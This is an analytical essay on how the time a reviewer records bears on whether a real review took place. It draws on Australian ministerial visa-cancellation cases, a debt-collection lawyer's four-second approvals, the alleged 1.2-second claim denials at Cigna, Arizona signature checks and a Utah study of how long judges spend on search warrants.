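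Chetcuti challenged this decision too, and the Federal Court of Australia ruled against him in *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020). He argued that nobody could properly consider more than 160 pages of complex material in an hour and decide whether to exclude a man who had lived in Australia for over 70 years. The minister's lawyers replied that the only question was whether this was possible.

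Justice Bromberg accepted neither argument. He reasoned that if the time was too short for even a cursory performance of the task, the minister failed to consider the case and the court need not look further. Having enough time for a cursory performance does not show that the minister did more than that, so the court must then examine the substance of what the minister did. An hour, with a detailed submission from the department to help, was not short enough to decide the matter by itself.

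Chetcuti pointed out that the reasons wrongly described some material as confidential and were wrong about who had issued him a warning in 2012. Bromberg agreed that a close reading of the papers would have revealed both errors, but thought them too minor to suggest that the minister had not engaged with what mattered. The reasons correctly stated how long Chetcuti had lived in Australia and that removal would cause him hardship.

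Under Bromberg's approach, the time a minister had can be enough to rule out consideration but never enough to establish it, which matches the strength of that evidence. The evidence for the hour came from the minister's side. The decision record supported it, and an adviser confirmed it nearly three hours after the decision because an official asked. Neither side disputed the figure, so the court did not have to consider how it was measured.

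### Ministers who record their own review time

The form the minister signed in *Carrascalao* had spaces for the date, time and place of the decision, but not for how long it had taken. In August 2017 the minister again recorded only when he signed. By July 2019 the record included a starting time, and an official emailed the minister's office to ask for the total time taken "in considering the submission and attachments". By June 2024 the signed decision included almost the same words, with a duration next to them.

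The department therefore seems to have begun recording review time sometime between August 2017 and July 2019, when it was losing cases because ministers had decided too quickly. None of these judgments states why. The department probably wanted evidence for the next case, and it may also have wanted ministers to slow down.

The recorded time was central to the Federal Court of Australia's *Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025). Victoria Po'oi, a New Zealander who had lived in Australia since infancy, lost her visa after receiving a three-year sentence for kidnapping and other offences. A tribunal restored it, but on Sunday 2 June 2024 the minister overruled the tribunal and cancelled it again. His 414-page brief contained a six-page submission, 17 pages of draft reasons and 111 attachments. The decision he signed at 2:22 pm recorded that he had taken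 1 hour and 40 minutes to consider "submission and attachments".

Po'oi first argued that the minister had not received the whole brief. The department had emailed his advisers an early copy that stopped at attachment O, and she said he had seen only 117 pages. The government called two witnesses in response. One had checked the document system the department uses to send papers to ministers, and found that it contained every attachment. The other, a liaison officer in the minister's office, described how staff printed each brief from that system, checked it against the index and ticked it off on a list. The officer remembered this brief because of the unusual surname, and because it had so many attachments that their labels went through the alphabet more than once. Justice McElwaine accepted both witnesses' evidence.

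This proved that the minister had the opportunity to consider the whole brief, but the evidence of whether he did was much weaker. The liaison officer said that he had been "meticulous" about lists of attachments that day, but her examples came from other cases. In one, he had put the papers aside until staff gave him a transcript of an audio file. The document system could not have supplied better evidence of his reading because he worked from printed copies, so even a record of who had opened each document would have covered only his staff.

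Po'oi mainly argued that the minister could not have engaged with the brief in the time he recorded. The judge, McElwaine, rejected this argument for several reasons. He took the recorded time to mean that the minister had considered as much of the material as the minister thought necessary, not that he had read every page. Po'oi had not alleged any fault in the department's summary. Her lawyer accepted that the minister did not have to read every word, but never said how much he did have to read. McElwaine also refused to infer anything from the fact that the minister did not testify, and pointed out that the minister had personally certified the time.

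McElwaine also objected to the argument's assumptions, including those about "the reading ability of the Minister" and how quickly he could sift and understand documents. He saw a risk that the court would end up deciding which parts of the brief mattered, which was the minister's job. His objection is a good reason for caution, but it cannot rule out all inferences from reading time. The judges in *Carrascalao* also had to assume something about how fast a minister can read and think. McElwaine did not criticise them for it, and he distinguished their case partly because the times there were much shorter. His objection is strongest when a fast reader could plausibly have finished in time.

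A recorded duration is still better evidence than a claim of "full consideration", because other people can check it. Po'oi could argue about the time only because the minister had written it down. The department had emailed its early copy at 12:38 am, so without his figure she would have faced a gap of almost 14 hours. Staff were preparing papers for several other cancellation decisions that weekend. If the minister recorded how long each one took, somebody could add up the times and compare the total with his hours in the office.

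Records of the time a minister spent on a file are easy to fake if nobody checks them. A minister can write a larger number, or count the time that the file lay open during a meeting. Anyone who has followed these cases also knows that a minister who spent 11 minutes will lose and that an hour has so far been enough to avoid losing.

A 2026 challenge failed on this point, as Po'oi's had. In the Federal Court of Australia's *XPLW v Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs* (2026), the minister had spent an hour and 15 minutes on a submission and its attachments. Justice Horan rejected the complaint that he had not personally considered the attachments. He quashed the decision anyway, partly because the minister had waited more than two years after a tribunal restored the man's visa, and partly because the minister had made findings about present circumstances without evidence. Three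 days later an appeal court held that this power has no implied time limit, according to 11 St James' *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v XMBQ* (2026), a case note from a barristers' chambers. That undermines Horan's reasoning about the delay, but not his separate finding about the lack of evidence. The papers did not contain that evidence, so the minister could not have found it by spending longer on them.

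The Federal Court of Australia still cites the earlier cases. Its decision in *TPTN v Assistant Minister for Immigration* (2026) cites the 2020 *Chetcuti* decision and a later appeal judgment in Po'oi's case, so McElwaine's judgment is not the final one in that case.

### What separates the successful challenges from the failed ones

| Case | Pages | Time | Source of the time | Did the court find a lack of consideration? |
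|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrascalao* (2017) | About 700 for two people | At most 43 minutes for both | Emails and signing times | Yes |
| *Chetcuti* (2019) | About 130 | At most 11 minutes | An email and the signing time | Yes, by two judges to one |
| *Chetcuti* (2020) | More than 160 | One hour | The decision record and an adviser's email | No |
| *Po'oi* (2025) | 414 | 1 hour 40 minutes | The minister's own signed record | No |

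The number of pages does not explain these results, since Chetcuti won with 130 and Po'oi lost with 414. In all four cases the minister adopted reasons drafted by the department, so that does not explain the results either. McElwaine put some weight on the fact that the statute in Po'oi's case listed nothing the minister had to consider. But the power in *Carrascalao* was similar in that respect, and the men still won.

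Other differences explain more:

- In the successful cases, the judges could work out when the minister started from messages that other people had sent for other reasons. In the failed ones, he had the papers for much longer than he said he had spent on them, and the only limit on the time was a figure from his own office.
- The successful challengers could say what the minister had to read. Chetcuti had the government's concession in 2019 that this meant most of the 130 pages. Po'oi did not identify any minimum, so the judge had nothing to compare with the 100 minutes.
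- The government called staff from the minister's office in Po'oi's case, and they answered the argument about missing papers. It called nobody from the office in *Carrascalao*, *Burgess* or the 2019 *Chetcuti* case, although the staff must have known roughly when the minister started.
- In 2019 Chetcuti could point to a false statement about the very thing in dispute, which was what the minister had considered. The errors he found in 2020 concerned details that made little difference to the decision.

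A large file also helps a challenger less now that *McQueen* has allowed ministers to rely on accurate summaries. The department had told the minister in *Carrascalao* to decide "after considering all of the material". The brief in Po'oi's case contained similar instructions, but McElwaine held that the department could not dictate how the minister used his power, and that the brief contained no request to look at a particular document. On that approach, a court hearing *Carrascalao* today would compare the 43 minutes mainly with the 41 pages of submissions and draft reasons. The two men might well still win, given how much the minister had to decide and how little time he had for each of them, but the government would have a much better argument than in 2017.

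## Cases in which computer records timed a reviewer in seconds

In *Chetcuti*, the judges had to work out the minister's 11 minutes from an email and a signing time. When a reviewer works on a screen, software may record the time directly, and in several American disputes the recorded time was a few seconds. American courts have sometimes treated such short times as proof of nominal review, but whether they do depends heavily on what the reviewer was supposed to be checking.

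### Four seconds to approve a lawsuit

In 2011, Pressler & Pressler, a New Jersey debt-collection law firm, sued Daniel Bock for about $8,000 of credit-card debt on behalf of Midland Funding, which had bought the debt from the bank. Bock settled that case for $3,000 but also sued the law firm. He argued that a lawyer's signature on the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, misled him by implying that a lawyer had looked into the matter.

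The federal judge Kevin McNulty, in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), described how the firm produced the complaint:

1. Midland sent the firm basic data about the debt, such as Bock's name and address, the balance and the dates of recent payments.
2. Staff checked that nothing was missing, and an outside company's software looked for deaths, bankruptcies, bad addresses and duplicate claims.
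3. The firm's own software repeated much of this and looked for signs that Bock had paid or hired a lawyer.
4. The firm sent Bock a form letter and waited 35 days.
5. Two more teams checked the data again, along with the time limit for suing and the choice of county. The second team put the data into a standard complaint.
6. The complaint joined a queue for Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved all the firm's New Jersey complaints and the first lawyer to see this one.

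Gulko worked with two monitors. One showed the draft complaint and the other a summary of the data, with any warnings that staff or software had added. He checked that the two matched, and looked at nothing else unless something seemed unusual. Then he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature. He averaged 300 to 400 complaints a day and sometimes reached 1,000.

On 20 October 2011, Bock's file was open on Gulko's computer for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. The daily total alone would have been much weaker evidence, since in an eight-hour day he could have averaged almost 43 seconds per complaint. The four-second record came from the firm's computers, and Gulko confirmed it in a sworn statement, so nobody disputed it.

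### What the lawyer's signature implied

The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act prohibits debt collectors from making misleading representations. Courts have held that a collection letter from a lawyer breaks this rule unless there was "meaningful attorney involvement", because the letter implies that a lawyer has formed a professional opinion about the debt. In one case, *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002), a lawyer had spent a few seconds on each account looking for gaps and errors in the data. The court called this no more than a "veneer" of compliance.

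McNulty applied the same rule to complaints. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer who signs it has done two things:

- drafted the complaint or reviewed it carefully;
- made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support the claim.

Gulko had done neither. McNulty did not think that anyone could carefully review a complaint by glancing between two screens for four seconds, or that any inquiry could "conceivably have occurred" in that time. There was separate evidence that nobody had made an inquiry. The complaint's first allegation was that Midland now owned Bock's account, but nobody at the firm had looked at the agreement that transferred the debt to Midland, or at Bock's contract with the bank.

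The four seconds therefore mattered less to the outcome than one might expect. If Gulko had kept the file open for ten minutes, he might have passed the first part of the test, but he still would not have learned whether Midland owned the debt, because neither screen showed this.

### Why the earlier checks did not help

The firm argued that debt cases are simple and that it could properly rely on its forms, staff and computers. McNulty saw nothing wrong with automation and wrote that the statute does not "mandate drudgery". But the earlier checks mostly covered whether Bock was alive, was bankrupt or lived in the right county, and whether the complaint matched Midland's data. They could not establish that the data was right. McNulty also held that work by staff who were not lawyers could not replace the signing lawyer's own review.

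He allowed that the four seconds might have carried less weight if Gulko had learned what the contract and the transfer agreement said in some other way. But Gulko's summary contained nothing about either document, so it would probably have been inadequate even under *McQueen*.

Gulko rejected about 1.5% of the day's complaints, so he was evidently responding to something, perhaps the warnings on his second screen. The evidence is consistent with his having done a clerical check quickly and competently when the law required him to make a legal judgement. His rejection rate and speed could not have shown which of the two he was doing without evidence of what was on his screens.

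### The appeal and the 2017 ruling

The firm appealed. Two federal agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission, filed a brief supporting Bock, arguing that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law blog, reported on the brief and described four seconds as Gulko's average, but McNulty gave the figure only for Bock's file.

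The appeal court did not decide how much review the law requires. While the appeal was pending, the US Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* that a person cannot sue in federal court over a statutory violation that caused no concrete harm. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, Judge Rendell (2016) sent the case back to McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered such harm and so had "standing" to sue.

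The firm argued that Bock had not been harmed, because he did not deny owing the money and poor legal work could have hurt only the firm's own client. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, replied that the harm lay in the false impression that a lawyer had reviewed the claim. He reasoned that debtors have a right to the truth about whether a review took place, even though they have no right to the review itself. Someone who believes that a lawyer has examined the claim may pay for a lawyer in response or accept a poor settlement. He reinstated the $1,000 judgment in Bock's favour.

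Under McNulty's approach, an approval matters because of what it tells other people. The firm in *Bock* would have lost even if the debt had been entirely real, because it had implied that a lawyer had reviewed the claim. In the Australian cases, by contrast, the minister's decision was invalid because he had failed to consider the material. The *Bock* ruling sets no general minimum for review. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017) noted that the appeal court had still not decided what meaningful involvement is.

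### An alleged 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to check whether a treatment on a claim matches the diagnoses that its policies cover. Drawing on internal documents and interviews with former executives, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them.

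Patients sued Cigna in California four months later. They allege that its doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They base this figure on the investigation.

The main ruling so far, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), decided which claims could go ahead. At that stage a judge generally has to assume that the patients' factual allegations are true. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a "medical director" would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that even on the patients' account it had kept this promise, because doctors used the system to make the denials. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed, holding that the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as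 a medical director pushes the button". That reading of the plans stands for now, but the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors only pushed a button.

Drozd's one finding about what had happened favoured Cigna. He found no genuine dispute that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six patients. One of Cigna's medical officers swore that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter, and that Cigna had no such letter for those three. The patients alleged that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but had no evidence of this. Drozd dismissed those three patients' complaints about the process. He also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

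In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admits using the process to speed up payment for common, cheap tests and treatments and to determine whether some of them are medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, Cigna calls the figure inaccurate but does not offer another. It says that doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It argues that they could do this efficiently because its policies, which were based on published research, already set out when each treatment was necessary.

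Even if the average is right, its meaning depends on how doctors handled the claims. The patients allege that doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands. If a doctor denied a batch of 500 claims after ten minutes, the average would be 1.2 seconds per claim, even if the doctor looked at no claim individually. If all 500 patients had the same test for the same diagnosis, the doctor might have used the ten minutes to decide properly that the policy did not cover it, or might have spent them on the phone and then denied the whole batch with one click. The average would be the same in both cases, and in neither would the doctor have considered whether any of the patients was an exception.

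Some patients will be exceptions, if only because their paperwork contains a mistake. Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, said that files prepared by the company's nurses sometimes had the wrong name, body part or disease (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). In one case she described, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the file; otherwise, the request would almost certainly have been denied. Her account is about requests for approval rather than PxDx, but it illustrates what a reviewer can miss by trusting earlier checks.

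Day also said that her bosses had told her to work faster or risk losing her job. Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on each decision. A doctor whose employer rewards speed has a reason to keep the recorded time short, unlike a minister who records his own review time. A short recorded time is still evidence of a short review, but it may also show that the reviewer had little choice.

### Where the Cigna case stands

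The case has not reached trial. Three patients were still pursuing the PxDx complaints until Abdulhussein Abbas left the case under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. The other two, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, still allege that Cigna broke its duties as an administrator of employees' health plans. Dababneh also has a claim under California's unfair-competition law, based on a state requirement that a competent licensed physician make these decisions.

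According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath. The lawyers were sharing this work with those in *Snyder*, a similar case in Connecticut. Both sides proposed that the patients ask the court on 29 October to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and that Cigna reply by 11 January 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The documents may include better evidence of what the doctors had on their screens and for how long.

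### Two or three seconds to compare signatures

Kari Lake, who lost the 2022 election for governor of Arizona to Katie Hobbs, claimed that Maricopa County had failed to verify signatures on early-ballot envelopes. State law required election officials to compare each signature with those in the voter's registration record. At a May 2023 trial in *Lake v. Hobbs*, an expert witness for Lake used the county's log data to calculate that reviewers had compared about 274,000 signatures in less than three seconds each, including about 70,000 in less than two.

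Judge Peter Thompson ruled against Lake. The statute required officials to compare the signatures but set no minimum time, and he would not add one. He reasoned that a reviewer needs only a brief look when the signatures have broadly consistent features. Lake had also called two signature reviewers as witnesses, and their descriptions of the work were evidence that comparisons had taken place.

Lake's case was especially hard to prove because of how she framed it. By the time of the trial, she had to show that the county had not carried out the verification, not just that some reviewers had done it badly. She also needed "clear and convincing" evidence, while most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Logs full of two-second comparisons may suggest that some reviewers were careless, but they are weak evidence that nobody compared anything. The ruling does not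 establish that the reviewers were careful.

### Why seconds can be enough for one task and not another

| | *Bock* | Cigna | *Lake v. Hobbs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer had to do | Review the complaint carefully and inquire into the facts and the law | Decide whether treatment was medically necessary | Compare a signature with others on file |
| Time | Four seconds for one file | An alleged average of 1.2 seconds | Less than three seconds for about 274,000 signatures |
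| What the time measured | How long the draft and data summary were open | Disputed; an average over many claims | How long each comparison took |
| What earlier checks covered | Basic data and obvious obstacles to suing | Whether the diagnosis matched the coverage policy | Nothing that replaced the comparison |
| Outcome | The court found no meaningful review | No finding on the time spent | The court found that Lake had not proved her claim |

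Comparing two signatures is quick because everything the reviewer needs can fit on one screen, and a match is often obvious at a glance. Finding out who owns a debt takes longer because the reviewer has to open a document, find the right part and connect it to the person in the complaint. Experience makes people faster at both, but Gulko could not have known from experience what was in a contract he had never seen.

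A short time counts more strongly against genuine review when the task usually takes much longer. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of genuine signature comparisons take less than three seconds, as do 90% of nominal ones. A comparison that quick has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56, which lowers a 50% chance of genuine review to about 36%. Now suppose that one in a thousand genuine reviews of a debt complaint takes four seconds or less, perhaps because the lawyer already knows the case, while 90% of nominal ones do. The ratio is then 0.001 / 0.90, which lowers the same 50% to about 0.1%.

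These figures are for a single case picked at random. A signature reviewer who is equally quick with every envelope, including those where the signatures look quite different, gives more reason for suspicion. A careful reviewer might spend two seconds on each of 95 obvious matches and 20 seconds on each of five doubtful ones, for an average of 2.9 seconds. Somebody who clicks "accept" every 2.9 seconds without looking has the same average, so an auditor would need the individual times and some way of knowing which signatures were difficult. This is another reason the alleged Cigna average is less informative than the four seconds in *Bock*.

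The time a file is open is usually only an upper limit on the time spent reviewing it. For Gulko, this limit was enough because there was no evidence that he had seen anything about Bock's case before the file opened. If the patients are right that Cigna's doctors never opened the files, there is no file-open time to measure, and the 1.2 seconds must come from something else, such as the time taken to sign off a batch.

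Earlier checks can justify a quick review, but only if they cover what the reviewer is responsible for and the reviewer can see the results. Cigna's argument is stronger than Pressler's because a coverage policy based on medical research addresses when a treatment is necessary, while nobody at Pressler had examined who owned Bock's debt. The weakness in Cigna's argument is that such a policy concerns a type of treatment, and the plans, as Drozd read them, promised that a doctor would make the decision.

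The CFPB had to turn these distinctions into instructions when it penalised Pressler in 2016 over its lawsuits for another client, New Century. It found that the firm's lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each case, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. Carlton Fields' *CFPB Sanctions Law Firm and Debt Buyer*, a law firm's note on the case, says that the agency got the times from Pressler's own software and that only 19 of Pressler's more than 300 employees were lawyers. The agency imposed a $1 million penalty on the firm and two of its partners. It also ordered them, before suing, to obtain and review documents showing that the debt was accurate and enforceable, and to keep electronic records showing that the firm followed proper procedures.

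The main requirement was therefore to review particular documents. A minimum review time would have been much easier to evade. Pressler could have programmed its system to reject "GD" until a file had been open for two minutes, and Gulko could have spent those two minutes looking at the same two screens.

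## Estimating the reading time a review needed

A two-minute minimum would treat a one-page complaint and a fifty-page one alike, although nobody could read the second in that time. A fairer estimate starts from the amount of material:

minimum time = words that had to be read ÷ reading speed + time for other steps

A review also includes opening attachments, filling in forms and thinking about the material. Nobody can say in general how long the thinking takes, so it is safest to estimate the reading time first and then see how much of the review time was left for the other steps.

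The estimate usually depends more on how many words the reviewer had to read than on how fast they read. Suppose a reviewer receives a 500-word AI summary of a 20,000-word case file. At an average speed, the summary takes about two minutes to read and the file another 84. Having to read the file as well as the summary therefore multiplies the estimate by about 40, while most adults' reading speeds differ by less than a factor of two.

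### How fast people read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most people read between 175 and 300 words a minute. Psychologists had long given 300 as the normal speed, but using that figure would make estimated reading times about a fifth shorter.

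Harder text takes longer to read. In one experiment that Brysbaert describes, people read easy passages at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. Word length predicts much of this difference, so Brysbaert suggests multiplying 238 words a minute by 4.6, the average number of letters in an English non-fiction word, and dividing by the text's own average. The difficult passages averaged 5.4 letters a word, which gives 203 words a minute. Reading speed also depends on the reader's purpose. In another experiment, people who expected to answer questions without looking back at the text slowed to 93 words a minute.

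Experts probably read faster. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of how judges review search warrants, cites evidence that law students read court opinions considerably faster than lay people do. Lawyers and judges also read more selectively, skimming what they think is irrelevant and rereading what is complex. But the studies behind these findings had fewer than 40 participants each, and nobody has rigorously measured how fast judges read.

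Expertise can speed up reading only to a point. Rayner, Schotter and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on speed reading in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* and found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. According to Brysbaert, they showed that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. A summary of their review by the Association for Psychological Science, *Speed Reading Promises Are Too Good to Be True, Scientists Find*, adds that the most effective "speed readers" are skimmers who already know the subject. Many professional reviewers fit that description. Skimming can give them the gist of a document, but it is a poor way to find the one detail that makes a case unusual.

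Brysbaert found little evidence that fast readers understand less than slow ones; if anything, fast readers do slightly better. Comprehension drops when people read faster than they comfortably can.

A speed of 238 words per minute cannot show that somebody had too little time to read something, because about half of all readers are faster. A challenger should instead use a speed that very few people exceed. Even if a reviewer had enough time to read the material slowly, that is little proof that they read it. Brysbaert describes a study in which students took 34 minutes to read a textbook chapter under observation in a laboratory, while others took 69 minutes at home and understood it no better. The students at home may have spent the extra 35 minutes daydreaming or answering messages.

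### Two ministers' papers

Two of the Australian cases give enough detail to estimate the reading time. In *Carrascalao*, 43 minutes was too little for two men's cases, and in *Po'oi*, the challenge to a recorded 100 minutes failed. The table assumes 300 words a page and allows no time for other steps.

| What the minister had to read | Words | Time at 238 words a minute | Time at 400 words a minute | Time he had | Speed he needed |
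|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carrascalao*: both submissions and both sets of draft reasons (41 pages) | 12,300 | 52 minutes | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 286 words a minute |
| *Po'oi*: the submission and draft reasons (23 pages) | 6,900 | 29 minutes | 17 minutes | 100 minutes | 69 words a minute |
| *Po'oi*: the whole brief (414 pages) | 124,200 | 8 hours 42 minutes | 5 hours 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1,242 words a minute |

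Neither court calculated this way, and the *Carrascalao* figures show why basing the decision on arithmetic would have been risky. An average reader would have run out of time, but a fast one would have finished with 12 minutes to spare. The result depends just as much on the assumed page length. At 250 words a page, typical of double-spaced text, an average reader would have needed exactly the 43 minutes available.

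The calculation still supports the court's finding, because it shows how little time the minister had for anything except reading. At an average reading speed he would have had no time left, and even at 400 words a minute he would have had only about six minutes left for each man.

In *Po'oi*, the result depends entirely on what the minister had to read. He had more than three times as long as an average reader needs to read the submission and draft reasons. To finish the whole brief, he would have had to read at a speed that Rayner and colleagues consider impossible without a severe loss of understanding. The dispute was therefore about law, and a more precise estimate of reading speed would not have helped either side.

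Timing another careful reader on the same document avoids some of these assumptions, and is better than multiplying two averages because it takes account of the layout and difficulty of the actual pages. The first *Chetcuti* appeal suggests this method, since the trial judge had needed more than 20 minutes for one 46-page attachment. At 20 minutes for 46 pages, the minister's 130 pages would take about 57 minutes, so he might just have finished if he started early and had the full 69 minutes. At 300 words a page, he would have had to read 565 words a minute even in that time, which appears to favour Chetcuti whichever starting time is right. The two estimates differ because either the judge read very fast or the pages held far fewer than 300 words.

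### How long Utah judges spend on search warrants

Police in the United States generally need a warrant, a judge's permission, to search a home or a phone. The officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge decides whether it establishes "probable cause", roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The person whose home or phone would be searched is not there to argue, so the judge's review is the main safeguard before the search.

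De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained records of 33,465 applications that Utah police made through the state's electronic warrant system between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded to the second when a judge first opened each application and when the judge decided it. As far as the researchers know, no other state records when a judge first opens an application. Without the opening time, they could not have separated review time from time in the queue.

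The median review took three minutes and three seconds, including the time the judge spent preparing the warrant. One review in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved more than 93% of applications the first time and 98% eventually. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for the online journal Jotwell, notes that the rates fall to about 90% and 97% if applications that officers withdrew count as unsuccessful.

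Short reviews predate electronic systems. For a study published in 1985, researchers sat in on 84 warrant proceedings and found that the median proceeding lasted two minutes and 12 seconds.

De Figueiredo and colleagues compared the length of each approved affidavit with the time the judge took to approve it. The median approved affidavit was 979 words long, which would take an average reader a little over four minutes, but the median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds. A substantial share of the approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole affidavit even at 650 words a minute. They concluded that judges had skimmed, or not read in full, at least half of the affidavits they approved.

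### Adjusting for standard wording and familiar cases

When the researchers presented early results, judges and academics objected that nobody needs to read every word of every affidavit. The researchers tested several versions of this objection:

- **Standard wording.** They subtracted 188 words that appear in nearly every affidavit, which reduced the median length to 791.
- **Facts only.** They used a language model to pick out the passages that set out the facts of the case. The median length of these was 465 words.
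- **Drink-driving cases.** Warrants for blood tests follow a formula and are urgent, because the alcohol in the blood is disappearing. Without them, the median approval time rose from 2:50 to 3:11.
- **Familiar text.** They removed every affidavit with a score of 0.9 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, for similarity to another one. The median fell slightly, to 2:38.
- **Resubmissions.** A judge who has already rejected an application may only need to check the correction. Counting first submissions alone, the median was 2:53.

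The last three adjustments hardly change the result. But the test for familiar text compared each affidavit with every other in the dataset, including those that different judges had read years apart, so it does not establish how often a judge had just read an almost identical affidavit about another suspect in the same investigation.

The facts-only adjustment matters more than the researchers' conclusion suggests. An average reader needs just under two minutes for 465 words, so a judge who took the median time to approve would have almost a minute left for everything else. If judges may skip the officer's qualifications and the standard wording, they could read everything that matters in a review of typical length. They would have little time to think about a difficult case, but many of these cases were probably not difficult.

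The fastest reviews are harder to defend. Judges approved 1,863 applications in a minute or less, not counting drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The median time for these was 43 seconds, and the median affidavit had 1,008 words, 438 of them about the facts. Reading just those 438 words in 43 seconds requires a speed of 611 words a minute and leaves no time for anything else, even the clicks needed to issue the warrant. These affidavits were about as long as the others and about as likely to resemble another affidavit, so the speed isn't explained by brevity or familiarity.

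The researchers picked 40 of these at random and read them. Some were short enough, or contained enough standard wording, to make a quick review reasonable. But one judge spent 46 seconds on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts before approving a nighttime search in which police could enter without knocking. Reading all of those words in that time would have required a speed of about 3,500 words a minute.

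Another judge spent 39 seconds on a request to search a phone. The affidavit had wrong information in some fields, and the judge issued a warrant that copied the mistake. It allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector, but did not say whose. The researchers thought the error was probably harmless, since the officer knew which phone to look for, but a judge who read the warrant through would probably have noticed it.

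### Did judges take longer over longer affidavits?

If judges were reading the affidavits, the longer ones should have taken more time. The correlation coefficient between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line. Using only the factual passages, it was 0.066. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that such a weak correlation suggests judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

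This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few extreme values can hide a relationship that holds in most cases. The researchers removed reviews longer than 60 hours but kept the rest, including an approval that took 43 hours. The judge presumably left that application open and forgot about it, rather than spending 43 hours reading the affidavit, so the recorded time had nothing to do with the application's length. A rank correlation, which compares the order of the times instead of the number of minutes, would be much less sensitive to such extreme values.

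The researchers' own figures for different types of crime suggest that some relationship exists. These are for affidavits that mention only one type:

| Type of crime | Median length in words | Median approval time | Words divided by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

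Affidavits in vice cases were about twice as long as those in motor-vehicle cases, and judges took nearly twice as long to approve them. The values in the last column vary fairly little. But most of the pattern comes from the contrast with motor-vehicle cases, and de Figueiredo and colleagues stress that approval times differ little among the other types. Vice cases may also take longer because they are harder, whatever their length.

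A regression also supports this conclusion. Reviews took about one extra minute for every 600 extra words, holding constant the judge's background, the district, the type of warrant and the time of the review. The relationship is statistically reliable, and the researchers call it moderately strong. Taken literally, it means that judges got through the extra text at about 600 words a minute, which is closer to scanning for particular words than to ordinary reading. This suggests that judges noticed how much text there was but did not read most of the extra text closely.

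### What the researchers could not establish

De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge limits in their data, most importantly that nobody knows how long a proper review of these applications takes or what share of them deserved approval. Probable cause is a low standard and officers have good reason to submit applications that meet it, so a 98% approval rate could be about right. The researchers also read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found that most appeared to meet the standard, though several had very thin grounds.

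The text of applications that judges denied or officers withdrew was unavailable, so the findings about length cover only approved applications. The recorded times, like Gulko's, are only upper limits on review time.

Recorded review times could also be too short. Some judges reported that the software logged them out in the middle of a review, and the clock may have restarted when they logged back in. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they acknowledge that their version of the data would probably not have revealed it. An organisation that plans to rely on review times should therefore record each opening and closing of a file, not just the first opening and the decision.

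### The Utah judiciary's reply

In April 2026 the Utah judiciary disputed the findings in a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants* (2026). It said it had warned the researchers about methodological problems and inaccurate data almost a year before publication, and that they had chosen not to make its suggested corrections. According to the judiciary's own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

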